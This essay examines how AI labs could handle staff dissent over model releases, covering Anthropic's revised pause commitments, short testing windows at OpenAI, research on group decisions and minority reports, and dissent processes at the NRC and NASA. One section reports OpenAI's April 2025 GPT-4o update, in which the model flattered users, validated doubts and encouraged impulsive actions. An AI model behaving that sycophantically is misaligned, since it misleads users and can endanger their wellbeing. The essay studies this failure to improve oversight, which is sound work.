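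Anthropic gave several reasons besides the argument that a lone pause would let less careful developers set the pace. The thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected, which left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation. It also feared that some of the higher safeguards were impossible for one company to put in place alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

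The company also reported that the old rule had worked at the levels reached so far. Having to meet a fixed standard had pushed its staff to build better filters against questions about chemical and biological weapons, and the company had activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. This supports strict rules for protections that a lab can build, but it is little evidence of whether a lab would obey a rule that required it to stop for a year.

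Many outsiders thought that Anthropic had broken its word. Zvi reports that some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth anything, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Anthropic's best reply is that it changed the rule openly, before it reached the levels it thought it could not meet. But a promise to pause is only valuable if it holds when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one as that time approached.

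The new conditions are also difficult for an employee to use. A dissenter now needs strong evidence about what rivals have built, what they will soon build and how well they protect it, whereas the old policy required knowledge of Anthropic's own model and safeguards. If the evidence is mixed, neither promise to delay applies.

Anthropic also revised its definition of a highly capable model in April 2026 and again in July. In July it decided that even if AI tools were dramatically speeding up research, a model would not necessarily have crossed the threshold if the overall pace of progress held steady. The company says that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and has been difficult to define. That is believable, and correcting a bad definition is better than keeping it. But a dissenter can't rely much on a threshold that the company revises as its models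 get closer to it.

Anthropic can pause even when it has not promised to. In April it clarified that it might do so outside the listed situations, and in November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop altogether if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Executives make these choices, and an employee who disagrees with them has no rule to invoke.

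### How long the testing takes

A threshold is of little use if evaluators run out of time before they can tell whether a model has crossed it. A well-known example is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The Wall Street Journal reported that September that executives wanted to present the model before Google's annual developer conference, which left safety staff nine days to do more thorough testing than originally planned. Staff worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their results, the Journal said. According to its sources, a later analysis found that the model exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's own report on the model, from August 2024, rated it just inside the "medium" band for persuasion, and OpenAI's rules allowed the release of models in that band. OpenAI had earlier told the Washington Post that the launch was stressful for its teams but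 that it had not cut corners on safety.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to examine its latest models. Some testers had less than a week with o3, whereas GPT-4's testers had six months before its release in 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can shorten testing without weakening it when evaluators already know what to look for, but it helps less with dangers that take weeks of use to discover.

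Less is known about 2026, because the labs do not routinely publish how long their evaluators had to test. Neither OpenAI's Preparedness Framework nor Anthropic's policy sets a minimum testing time. Anthropic asks outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days, but they receive a report at about the same time as the board, after executives have approved it.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after determining that it might be Critical. OpenAI said that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test protections, but did not say how long any test lasted. On 1 September it described a new wave of attacks by its internal red-teaming systems as still in progress. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that new rounds had validated the improvements. This left little time for anyone troubled by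 the results to write an objection and have it considered. It doesn't show that the testing was inadequate, because automated systems can run many attacks in two days.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

Evaluators can also have a concern that no test measures. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes such a case. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger people's mental health.

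Several changes had looked beneficial individually. One rewarded the model during training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experts talk to each new model before release, which it called "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-launch tests measured it.

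The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It released the update, and later said this was the wrong call. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

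The experts were at a disadvantage because their concern had no score or threshold, and the launch could proceed without anyone showing that they were mistaken. The user trial measured whether people liked the model, which was not what the experts were worried about. People often like being flattered, so the fault may have improved the trial result that seemed to outweigh the experts' doubts.

OpenAI's safety framework would not have helped them. The version OpenAI had published ten days earlier tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, including that OpenAI can measure it. This keeps the framework focused, but concerns that nobody can measure yet have to be raised elsewhere. Sycophancy would also have fallen well short of the framework's definition of severe harm.

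Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, develop tests for sycophancy, let some users try updates early and announce even subtle changes. The first promise was the most important because it gave testers' impressions a formal role in launch decisions.

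One case is not enough to establish how often such impressions are right. Expert testers may have felt uneasy about other updates that caused no trouble, and OpenAI has not published a count. But delaying this update for a few days to find out why the model felt wrong would have been far less disruptive than publicly reversing it.

### Three rules and what they cost

A lab could guarantee its evaluators a minimum testing period, for example four weeks for a frontier model and three days for a minor update. Managers would then have to set the launch date around the testing, and an evaluator who needed the third week would not have to ask for it. At $300 million a month, a four-week delay would cost up to about $280 million, and less if the lab would have spent some of that time testing anyway. Delay also matters to a lab in a race. When Anthropic postponed its next model in November 2026,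 Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Four weeks would still be too short for some questions. Anthropic supported a large laboratory study of biological risk, but found that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

A guaranteed testing period means little if the model changes in the last week. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had tested earlier versions of some models instead of the ones it released, though the company said they were basically identical. Most late changes are repairs. If each one restarted a four-week testing period, three repairs would add three months, and engineers would have a reason to leave smaller faults alone. A sensible compromise is to restart the full period after further training that could affect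 the model's abilities or behaviour, and to repeat only the relevant tests after a change to a filter. The reviewers should decide which applies, because the launch team will tend to describe any change as small.

OpenAI's framework has a weaker version of this rule. An incremental update needs a new review if it brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. A lab has to test the update to discover such an increase, so it should run a short set of automated tests on every version.

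Finally, a lab could let qualitative concerns block a release for a limited time. For example, if two testers independently wrote that something was wrong, the launch would wait up to five working days while they and the model's developers worked out what evidence would confirm the concern or rule it out. In April 2025, the testers and developers might have given the model a series of bad plans and counted how often it praised them. The launch team would then have had to respond to a number instead of a vague impression.

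Such a rule will produce false alarms. If a lab ships 30 updates a year and testers hold one in five for the full five days, it loses 30 working days across six launches. Some testers will object to a change of style because they dislike it, and others may use the hold to slow a rival team. Requiring two people and a written reason should discourage such holds, as should recording which concerns proved justified. After a year or two, the lab could also use these records to judge how reliable its testers' impressions are.

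## Running the review and recording minority views

Once the testing is over, the advisers meet to discuss the results. A red-teamer may know about a jailbreak, a security engineer about a gap in the monitoring, and a biologist about a test that was too easy. Each fact alone might not be enough to stop a launch, but together they could be. The advisers can combine them only if each mentions what the others don't know, and experiments since the 1980s have found that people in groups are bad at this.

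### Facts that only one person knows

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, and the other two had four of each. In 18 groups every member read all of these points, and 83% of the groups chose A. In another 38 groups every member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. The members of each group still had all eight good points between them, but only 18% of these groups chose A.

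Discussion did not correct the students' first impressions. Among those with scattered information, slightly fewer supported A after the meeting than before it. Stasser and Titus concluded from what the students remembered afterwards that groups tend to dwell on points that everyone knows and that favour the option people already like. All seven groups that chose A had started with at least two members who preferred it.

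A point that everyone knows also comes up more often, and *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes how people tend not to discount repetition. If six advisers each mention the same reassuring test score, the group can mistake it for six separate reasons to release the model.

Other researchers have repeated the result many times. Lu, Yuan and McLeod pooled 65 such experiments in a 2012 meta-analysis. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, they found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the information was split among members than when everyone had all of it. Even when Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, groups chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

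*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch) combined 72 studies covering 4,795 groups. Groups that shared more information performed better, with a correlation of 0.42 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). It was 0.50 for sharing facts that only some members had, and 0.32 for talking openly in general. People also shared more when they resembled one another and when more of them could have found the answer alone. The groups with the most to gain from sharing information therefore shared the least, which is discouraging for a safety review made up of specialists in different fields.

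A long and friendly meeting may achieve little if it doesn't bring out facts that only one member knows. In *Information pooling* (Winquist and Larson, 1998), groups of three had to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed the facts given to just one member.

### Before the meeting

The lab should send its advisers the evidence early, perhaps three working days before an ordinary review and a week before a frontier release. In many of the experiments, participants had to hand back their papers before the discussion, and Lightle and colleagues' analysis suggests that they failed to share some facts because they had forgotten them. Advisers should do better if they have the papers in front of them. The papers should include the evaluators' own notes as well as the summary, and each specialist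 could add a short list of things colleagues probably don't know.

Each adviser writes a judgement before talking to the others and sends it only to the chair. Half a page is enough for a recommendation, an estimate of the chance of serious harm, the main reason for it, and the evidence that would change the adviser's mind. The lab then has a record of what each adviser thought before hearing what the chief executive wanted.

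The chair should not begin the meeting by reading out the totals. *Knowing others' preferences degrades the quality of group decisions*, by Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, reports four experiments. In three of them, some participants received invented reports of the other members' preferences. They paid less attention to the information that followed, so they were less likely to find the best option than participants who received no reports. Groups that began by stating their preferences also did far worse, according to BPS Research Digest. Mojzisch told the Digest that 90% of group discussions start this way.

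Private judgements have a drawback too. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues, in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, examine how individuals tend to stick to their first preference, which can lead a group to the wrong decision even when its members share what they know. Writing down a verdict could strengthen this tendency. An estimate such as "a 20% chance that the safeguards fail" is probably easier to revise than "release", and the advisers should write a second estimate after the discussion. If five of them have moved towards release and none can say which fact changed their mind, the chair should ask what happened.

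### Who speaks first

The chair can start by asking each specialist for the facts on their list, then hear the objections, and then the case for release. The most senior person speaks last.

*Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) provides the best support for hearing objections early. The researchers asked students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates, gave each student a misleading part of the information, and formed groups of three based on the students' private preferences. When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, only 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the right one. When the members preferred different candidates but were all wrong, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose correctly. When the members disagreed and one of them preferred the right candidate, 26 of 42 groups (62%) chose correctly.

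An objector can help a group even when the objector is wrong. Groups whose members disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed from the start, and mentioned 71% of the available facts, compared with 54%. Members of one group that agreed shared their preferences and chose a candidate without mentioning any facts. At a lab, an evaluator who is mistaken about a jailbreak might still prompt a colleague to recheck the monitoring and find a real fault there. But most groups whose members all preferred a wrong candidate still chose badly. The researchers also could not assign people to groups entirely at random, because they could not control who preferred the right candidate.

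These results need not conflict with Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's. A show of hands reveals only which side is winning. An objection also reveals a preference, but it gives the advisers something to examine as well. The chair should therefore ask objectors for their evidence before asking how they would vote.

Junior staff should speak before senior staff for a similar reason. People who hold facts that nobody else has tend to speak less, and colleagues take them less seriously, particularly if they are junior. An evaluator two years out of university will find it easier to call a test unfinished before the head of research has called it excellent. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, and that one dissenter frees others to speak, even if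 the dissenter is wrong.

The evidence for having the leader speak last is less direct. Irving Janis recommended that leaders keep their preferences to themselves at first to protect against groupthink. However, *Alive and well after 25 years*, a review of groupthink research, notes that only a few of the studies based on historical cases tested the theory. In most experiments on preferences, the participants were equals, and a chief executive's preference would probably distract people more than a fellow student's. The leader still has to speak eventually, because advisers who never learn what the leader thinks can't correct a misunderstanding.

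The chair needs to be a neutral honest broker, with no vote and no responsibility for the launch date. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch found that groups shared more information in structured discussions, and that sharing facts only some members knew was more closely related to performance in those discussions (a correlation of 0.46, against 0.34 in free discussion). A simple form of structure is an on-screen list that gives each new fact one line, however many people mention it. At OpenAI, someone other than the advisory group's chair would need to run the meeting, because that chair has a stake in the result.

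### Assigned critics and real ones

If nobody objects, the chair can assign someone to do so. Management researchers have studied two methods. A devil's advocate criticizes the proposed plan. In dialectical inquiry, the critic also presents a rival plan built on different assumptions, and the group debates both. Researchers usually compare these methods with consensus groups, whose members talk until they agree.

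In 1986 David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared the three methods in a laboratory study. Both kinds of assigned conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and readier to accept the decision. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-rising middle managers and found that groups with assigned conflict again made better decisions than consensus groups but accepted them less readily. Managers in the conflict groups also rethought their own assumptions more. The choice between the two conflict methods made no difference. With practice, groups made better and faster decisions, and their members liked the process more.

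In *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) also found that groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations than their average member, whereas consensus groups did not. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of this research as evidence that assigned conflict improves decisions, but caution that the improvement may come from the structure these methods give a discussion rather than from the disagreement.

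Nemeth doubts that assigning someone to dissent brings the benefits of sincere dissent. She describes two of her experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, participants in groups of four considered how much to award an injured person for pain and suffering. They sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could control every message. Each participant favoured a low award and saw one other person argue for a high one. The arguments were the same for everyone, but some participants believed that this person meant them, while others knew that the experimenter had asked the person to play devil's advocate.

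Participants who faced a dissenter they thought sincere produced more thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting what they already believed, and seemed to be convincing themselves that they had been right.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then tested more convincing versions of the assigned critic. It compared a sincere dissenter with three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. After eight rounds of discussion about a management problem, participants listed as many solutions as they could. Only those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions. Even a devil's advocate who believed the argument did not have this effect when participants knew that the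 experimenter had assigned it.

One explanation Nemeth offers is that people don't try hard to persuade someone who is playing a part, because they can't change that person's mind. This may be why Johnson's advisers found it easy to listen to George Ball once they began treating him as a devil's advocate. A lab can weaken a worried evaluator's objection in the same way by thanking them for "playing devil's advocate".

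Nemeth's experiments are limited because the sincere dissenters also followed a script and the researchers counted thoughts and solutions, not correct decisions. But *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) found a similar result with 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations. Some groups of three had a real disagreement and others used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group limited its search to information that supported its preferred option. Real disagreement prevented this bias more effectively than devil's advocacy did.

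An assigned critic is therefore probably better than none, but worse than someone who has doubts. The Catholic Church has used both. From 1587 it had a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood, and it abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but it had heard the case from someone who believed it. A lab could likewise look through the private judgements for the adviser with the most doubts, or bring in an outside researcher who thinks the release is a mistake. It should assign a critic only if it can find neither.

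Critics of either kind can cause friction. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better choices than groups in free discussion when information was scattered among members, but also had more personal conflict, which could make the decision harder to carry out. The paper advises managers to use the method only in teams that are used to criticising ideas.

### Students and executives

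Most participants in this research were students who had just met and worked together for an hour or two on an invented problem. Advisers at a lab have expertise, papers and more time. They also have bosses, shares in the company and colleagues they will keep working with, and no experimenter can tell them afterwards which answer was right.

Coffeng, Van Steenbergen and colleagues (2021), in *Quality of group decisions by board members*, ran a similar test on 141 board members of Dutch non-profit organisations. Groups of three had to choose a manager from three candidates. When eight board members saw all the information in a trial run, all eight picked the best candidate. When the researchers split it among the group members, only 8 of the 42 groups that reached a decision (19%) picked the best candidate, almost exactly the students' rate in 1985. In 35 groups a majority preferred the same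 candidate before the discussion, and 29 of those groups chose that candidate. The board members were fairly confident and satisfied, but more confident or satisfied groups were no more likely to be right.

Half of the groups also used a discussion procedure. In some, each member drew a card and presented the candidate named on it. In others, the members filled in a table of strengths and weaknesses. Three of the 21 groups with a procedure chose the best candidate, compared with five of the 21 without one. The difference is too small to show that the procedures did harm, but they didn't help much. Members who used them talked for longer and felt they had weighed the arguments better.

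This result casts the most doubt on fixing a release review with a better agenda. It comes from a small experiment in which board members had only 15 minutes, had to give up their papers, and weren't told that their information differed. A lab can avoid all three handicaps. Even so, seniority does not seem to protect people from neglecting information that only one of them has, and a procedure can make them feel careful without improving their choice.

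*The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combined data from 78 articles on top managers who disagreed about their company's strategy. The disagreement damaged their relationships, disrupted the exchange of information and hurt the company's results. A dispute about a company's overall direction can run for years, whereas an objection to one release has a definite subject and can end with a decision. But if safety and product staff repeat the same dispute at every review, a lab could easily suffer the same harm. It helps to keep each objection tied to one model, one risk and one proposed remedy.

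The experiments are therefore better evidence of what goes wrong in meetings than of how much a remedy will help. A lab that invites a dissenter should not expect its success rate to rise from 7% to 62%.

### The minority report

Even in a well-run discussion, the wrong side sometimes wins. In Schulz-Hardt and colleagues' experiment, 16 of the 42 groups with a member who preferred the right candidate still chose a wrong one, and nobody above those groups could correct the mistake. At a lab, the advisers only recommend, so the decider can still overrule them after hearing from the person they outvoted.

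A minority report is a written dissent sent to the decider with the majority's recommendation. Eisenhower's Planning Board used short passages of this kind. No experiment described here tests such reports directly, but they avoid the main weakness of group discussion, because a fact that the majority ignored can still reach the decider.

A dissenter's report should be short, perhaps two pages, because a chief executive may not read twenty. It should state what could go wrong, how likely the dissenter thinks it is, the evidence, and what the lab should do instead. The recommendation should be specific enough to act on, such as "Wait two weeks and repeat the test with the new filter" rather than "I am uncomfortable with this launch." The dissenter writes the report, and nobody else may edit it. If it contains dangerous technical details, the dissenter can move them to an annex that fewer people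 may read. Several dissenters can write jointly if they agree, but nobody should press them to merge different objections into one.

The dissenter also needs a deadline, for example 24 hours after the meeting, so that a late report can't hold up a release. The majority may add a reply, which the dissenter should see before it goes to the decider. This process takes longer than a vote, and some people will write reports mainly to protect themselves if something goes wrong. Limiting reports to two pages and requiring them to propose a remedy should discourage this, but won't prevent it.

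The decider then records the decision and the reasons for it. A useful record contains the advisers' estimates from before and after the discussion, each objection with the answer to it, and any conditions on the release. It should also include a prediction that the lab can check. For example, if the decider expects a filter to stop 95% of harmful requests, they should write that down, along with the date when someone will check it. Anyone who later hears an appeal will need this record.

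### How many objectors should be enough?

A minority report leaves the decision with one person. A lab could also let a set number of objectors delay a release automatically. The right number depends on how often reviewers notice real flaws and how often they raise false alarms. All figures in the following example are invented.

Suppose seven reviewers judge each release independently. Each one spots a serious flaw and objects with probability 0.4, and objects to a sound release with probability 0.1. If the release is flawed, the chance that nobody objects is 0.6⁷, or about 0.028, and the chance that exactly one reviewer objects is 7 × 0.4 × 0.6⁶, or about 0.131. At least two reviewers therefore object to a flawed release with probability 1 − 0.028 − 0.131, or about 84%. For a sound release, that probability is 1 − 0.9⁷ − 7 × 0.1 × 0.9⁶, or about 15%.

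Suppose that 5% of releases are flawed. Out of 1,000 releases, 50 are then flawed and 950 are sound.

| Objectors needed for a delay | Flawed releases delayed | Sound releases delayed | Share of delays that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four (a majority) | 14 (29%) | 3 (0.3%) | 85% |
| Three | 29 (58%) | 24 (3%) | 54% |
| Two | 42 (84%) | 142 (15%) | 23% |
| One | 49 (97%) | 496 (52%) | 9% |

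A majority rule almost never delays a sound release, but it misses most of the flawed ones. If two objectors are enough to delay a release, the lab delays 184 releases, of which 42 are flawed, or about 4.4 delays for each flawed release caught. This rule is better than no delay rule if a serious flaw harms the lab and the public more than about 4.4 times as much as a delay does, and if the lab uses the delay to find and repair the flaw.

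The two-objector rule also has to be better than requiring three objectors or one. Lowering the requirement from three to two catches 13 more flaws and causes 131 more delays, or about ten delays for each extra flaw caught. Lowering it from two to one causes about 55 delays for each extra flaw caught. At the earlier figure of $50 million for a five-day hold, requiring two objectors is the best choice if an averted flaw would have cost between about $500 million and $2.8 billion. If it would have cost more, one objector should be enough, although a lab would probably soon drop a rule that delayed half of its sound releases.

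The weakest assumption is that the reviewers judge independently. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people deciding whether a suspect is guilty. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows a different fact that points to innocence. Each leans towards "guilty", so counting their votes produces a confident but wrong verdict, even though together they know three facts that point to innocence and only two that point to guilt.

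Reviewers at a lab may miss the same flaws because they read the same report, used the same tests and learned their methods from the same people. Suppose that none of the seven reviewers knows how to look for half of all serious flaws, and that each spots any given flaw in the other half with probability 0.8. Each still finds 40% of flaws overall, but the two-objector rule now catches only 50% of flawed releases instead of 84%, and the lab delays about 6.7 releases for each flawed one it catches. A majority rule would catch 48%, so requiring two objectors instead of four gains almost nothing. The lab would do better to replace two of the reviewers with people who use different methods.

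The rule also assumes that reviewers object only when they are worried. If one of the seven objects to everything, one more objection is enough to delay a release, and the lab delays 47% of its sound releases instead of 15%. Two people who agree to object every time can delay all of them. Reviewers may also keep quiet out of fear. If four do so because the chief executive wants the launch, the remaining three produce the two objections needed to delay a flawed release only 35% of the time.

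The lab can prevent some of this. It can first count the private judgements, before the reviewers have influenced one another, and let only the person who raised an objection withdraw it. It should also accept new objections after the discussion, since some flaws become visible only when people combine what they know. It can require each objector to name evidence that someone else can check. It can also record how the objections turned out, which would let it replace the invented probabilities with estimates based on its own reviews.

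### Signs of an empty ritual

A review can follow all these steps and still not affect releases. The experiment with Dutch board members suggests that asking the advisers whether they found the review useful won't reveal this.

One warning sign is that the same designated critic speaks at every review. Colleagues learn what that person will say and stop preparing an answer, and others with doubts may assume the critic will raise them. If the critic sincerely holds the objection, the lab should stop treating it as part of a role. If the lab has to assign a critic, it should at least rotate the job and give each critic a few days and some computing power to look for real problems.

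Minutes that are always unanimous are another warning sign. In the example above, all seven reviewers would approve a sound release only 48% of the time, so the chance of ten unanimous approvals in a row would be about 1 in 1,600. Real reviewers may be more accurate than those in the example, and the product team may have fixed the problems before the meeting. The private judgements show which explanation is right. If three advisers had serious doubts on Monday and the minutes of Wednesday's meeting record none, someone should be able to point to the evidence that resolved them.

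Objections can also weaken each time somebody summarises them. Suppose an evaluator writes that a filter missed 30 of 100 harmful requests and that the release should wait. The team's summary mentions "gaps in filter coverage", and the slide for the chief executive lists "residual risk, mitigations in progress". Both leave out the number and the request to wait, though nobody has lied. The chair can catch this by showing the final slide to the evaluator and asking whether it still contains the objection.

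A lab can also test its process on a past release that went wrong. It would choose advisers who don't know the case, give each of them a different part of the evidence available at the time, give all of them the reassuring test scores that everyone saw, and run the usual meeting. OpenAI could do this with its sycophantic 2025 update, though it would need advisers who haven't heard of it. If the advisers approve the release without discussing the testers' unease, the lab has learned in an afternoon that its process can miss such concerns.

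## Answering and appealing a dissent: nuclear regulation, spaceflight and drug approval

A minority report delivers an objection to the decision-maker, who can still read it and do nothing. Three US agencies have rules for answering and appealing such objections. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, NASA sends astronauts into space, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell. Experts at all three have formally opposed their superiors' decisions, and enough of the records are public to compare the rules with what people did.

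### Objecting to a draft at the NRC

The NRC does much of its work through documents, and several colleagues usually have to agree to a draft before a manager signs it. Someone who disagrees can use the non-concurrence process, which the NRC (2020) describes in a directive.

Employees who wrote, contributed to or reviewed a draft, or who have to agree to it, can file a non-concurrence. Other employees need management's permission, and contractors cannot file. Dissenters normally have to try an informal discussion first. They then fill in a form giving their reasons, the possible effect on the agency's mission, and what they would do instead.

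An executive, normally the one above the person who will sign the document, is responsible for answering the dissent. A coordinator writes a short summary of the issues and agrees on it with the dissenter, so that both sides are arguing about the same thing. If the dissenter has asked for a written evaluation, the coordinator records what the agency did about the objection and why, in enough detail for an independent reader to follow. The form then goes back to everyone who has to agree to the draft, including those who have already agreed, and any of them may change their mind.

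The process has no fixed time limit. The NRC tries to finish within the document's normal schedule, but managers should extend the schedule if the objection needs more time, and they may not hold the dissenter responsible for the delay. The signer normally has to wait until the evaluation is complete before signing. In rare cases the signer can sign sooner, but only after coordinating with the director of the Office of Enforcement, which runs the programme. If the document goes to the commissioners who head the agency, the form goes with it.

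This process gives a dissenter much that a minority report does not, most importantly a pause and an answer. Its main weakness is that the answer comes from the managers who are producing the document. Also, if the dissenter eventually agrees, the official document doesn't show that anyone objected, although the NRC keeps the form.

### Objecting after the decision

Once the NRC has adopted a position, an employee or contractor can challenge it by filing a Differing Professional Opinion (DPO). Under a directive from the NRC (2023), the case goes through these steps:

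1. The dissenter describes the disputed position, the safety significance of the issue, the likely consequences if nothing changes, and an alternative. The dissenter can also propose members for the review panel. Someone who wants confidentiality can file through a manager.
2. The programme's manager screens the case within 10 business days, and has another 10 to try to settle it informally.
3. The agency sets up a panel within 10 business days. It normally has three members, one of them from the dissenter's list. The chair usually comes from another office and can't be the dissenter's supervisor. As far as possible, nobody on the panel helped to form the disputed position.
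4. The panel investigates and reports within 75 business days. Its recommendations are not binding.
5. A senior manager decides within 30 business days and gives the dissenter the reasons in writing. This is normally the head of the office where the disputed document originated.
6. An employee can appeal within 15 business days to the agency's executive director or, for some offices, to the commissioners. Contractors cannot appeal. The agency aims to decide an appeal within 77 business days, and that decision is final.

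The first five steps add up to 135 business days, or about six months. With an appeal, the process can take more than ten months. The deadlines are only goals. When the case closes, management asks what the dissenter wants and then decides whether to publish the file.

Six months is too slow for some decisions. *NRC's Decision Making* (Lochbaum, 2017) describes a case at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, where one of a reactor's two emergency diesel generators exploded during a test. The licence allowed the reactor to run for 10 days with one generator out of service. The owner asked for 21 days and then 62, the NRC approved both requests, and staff filed DPOs against the approvals. On today's schedule, the first decision on a DPO would arrive about four months after a 62-day permission expired. Under the NRC's directive, managers should act, as appropriate, on a filing that appears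 to have immediate safety significance, but they have to recognise the danger themselves before the panel has examined the filing.

### How often people use these processes, and what they fear

Few NRC employees file dissents. The NRC (2014) counted 28 DPOs in the decade from 2004. It had decided 24 of them, and the dissenter had withdrawn one. The agency had about 3,700 employees at the time, so fewer than one in a thousand filed a DPO in a typical year. Non-concurrences are more common, but a chart on an NRC poster shows no more than 25 a year between 2007 and 2019.

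A low count could mean that informal discussion settles most disagreements. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, an internal NRC review, notes that the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year and can't measure how many disputes are settled informally. The count can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so Harrison rejected it as a measure of success. Managers and other interviewees largely agreed that the NRC should keep both processes even if they never changed a decision, because staff ought to have a formal way to be heard. An agency that holds this view might not notice if its process had stopped affecting decisions.

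Government Executive (2014) reported an NRC survey in which only 32% of people who had filed a dissent thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. A quarter said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards.

People who have never filed also have this fear. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains an Office of Enforcement study of reprisal. In a 2015 survey, about 62% of employees said they would be willing to use the two processes and about 15% said they would not. Of those unwilling, 82% cited fear of negative consequences, or about one in eight of all employees surveyed. About a third of all employees thought that using the processes would harm a person's career, and about half did not know.

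The extent of reprisal is harder to establish. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, checked claims that managers had lowered the performance ratings of people who filed non-concurrences. Several ratings did fall in the next period, but the inspector general could not show that the objections were the cause. The study found only about five formal reports of reprisal in three years. It concluded that the data did not prove reprisal was pervasive, but that people might be afraid to report it. The NRC had no specific procedure for investigating reprisal against dissenters at the time, but it has since adopted one.

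The share of NRC employees who thought it was safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, although nearly all of the improvement came before 2009. But the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Safety Culture and Climate Survey* (2020), which 2,132 of 2,802 employees completed, found that opinion of the agency had worsened in every comparable category. Fewer than half of the answers about the dissent processes were favourable, and employees who were not supervisors rated these processes significantly lower than the agency as a whole did. A lab that surveyed only its managers would probably overestimate how welcome dissent is.

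### Challenger

NASA had no such procedure in January 1986, when engineers tried to stop the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. The presidential inquiry led by William Rogers reconstructed what happened.

The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a teleconference with NASA managers. An unusually cold night was forecast. Rubber O-rings sealed the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would not seal quickly enough to hold back burning gas. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous flight.

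NASA's managers attacked the recommendation. One said he was appalled by it, and another asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers asked for a few minutes to confer in private and took about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued their case again and stopped when they saw nobody was listening. A senior executive then told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers present voted to launch, without polling the engineers, and Thiokol sent NASA a signed recommendation to launch.

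Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning, killing all seven people aboard. The air temperature at launch had been 36°F (2°C).

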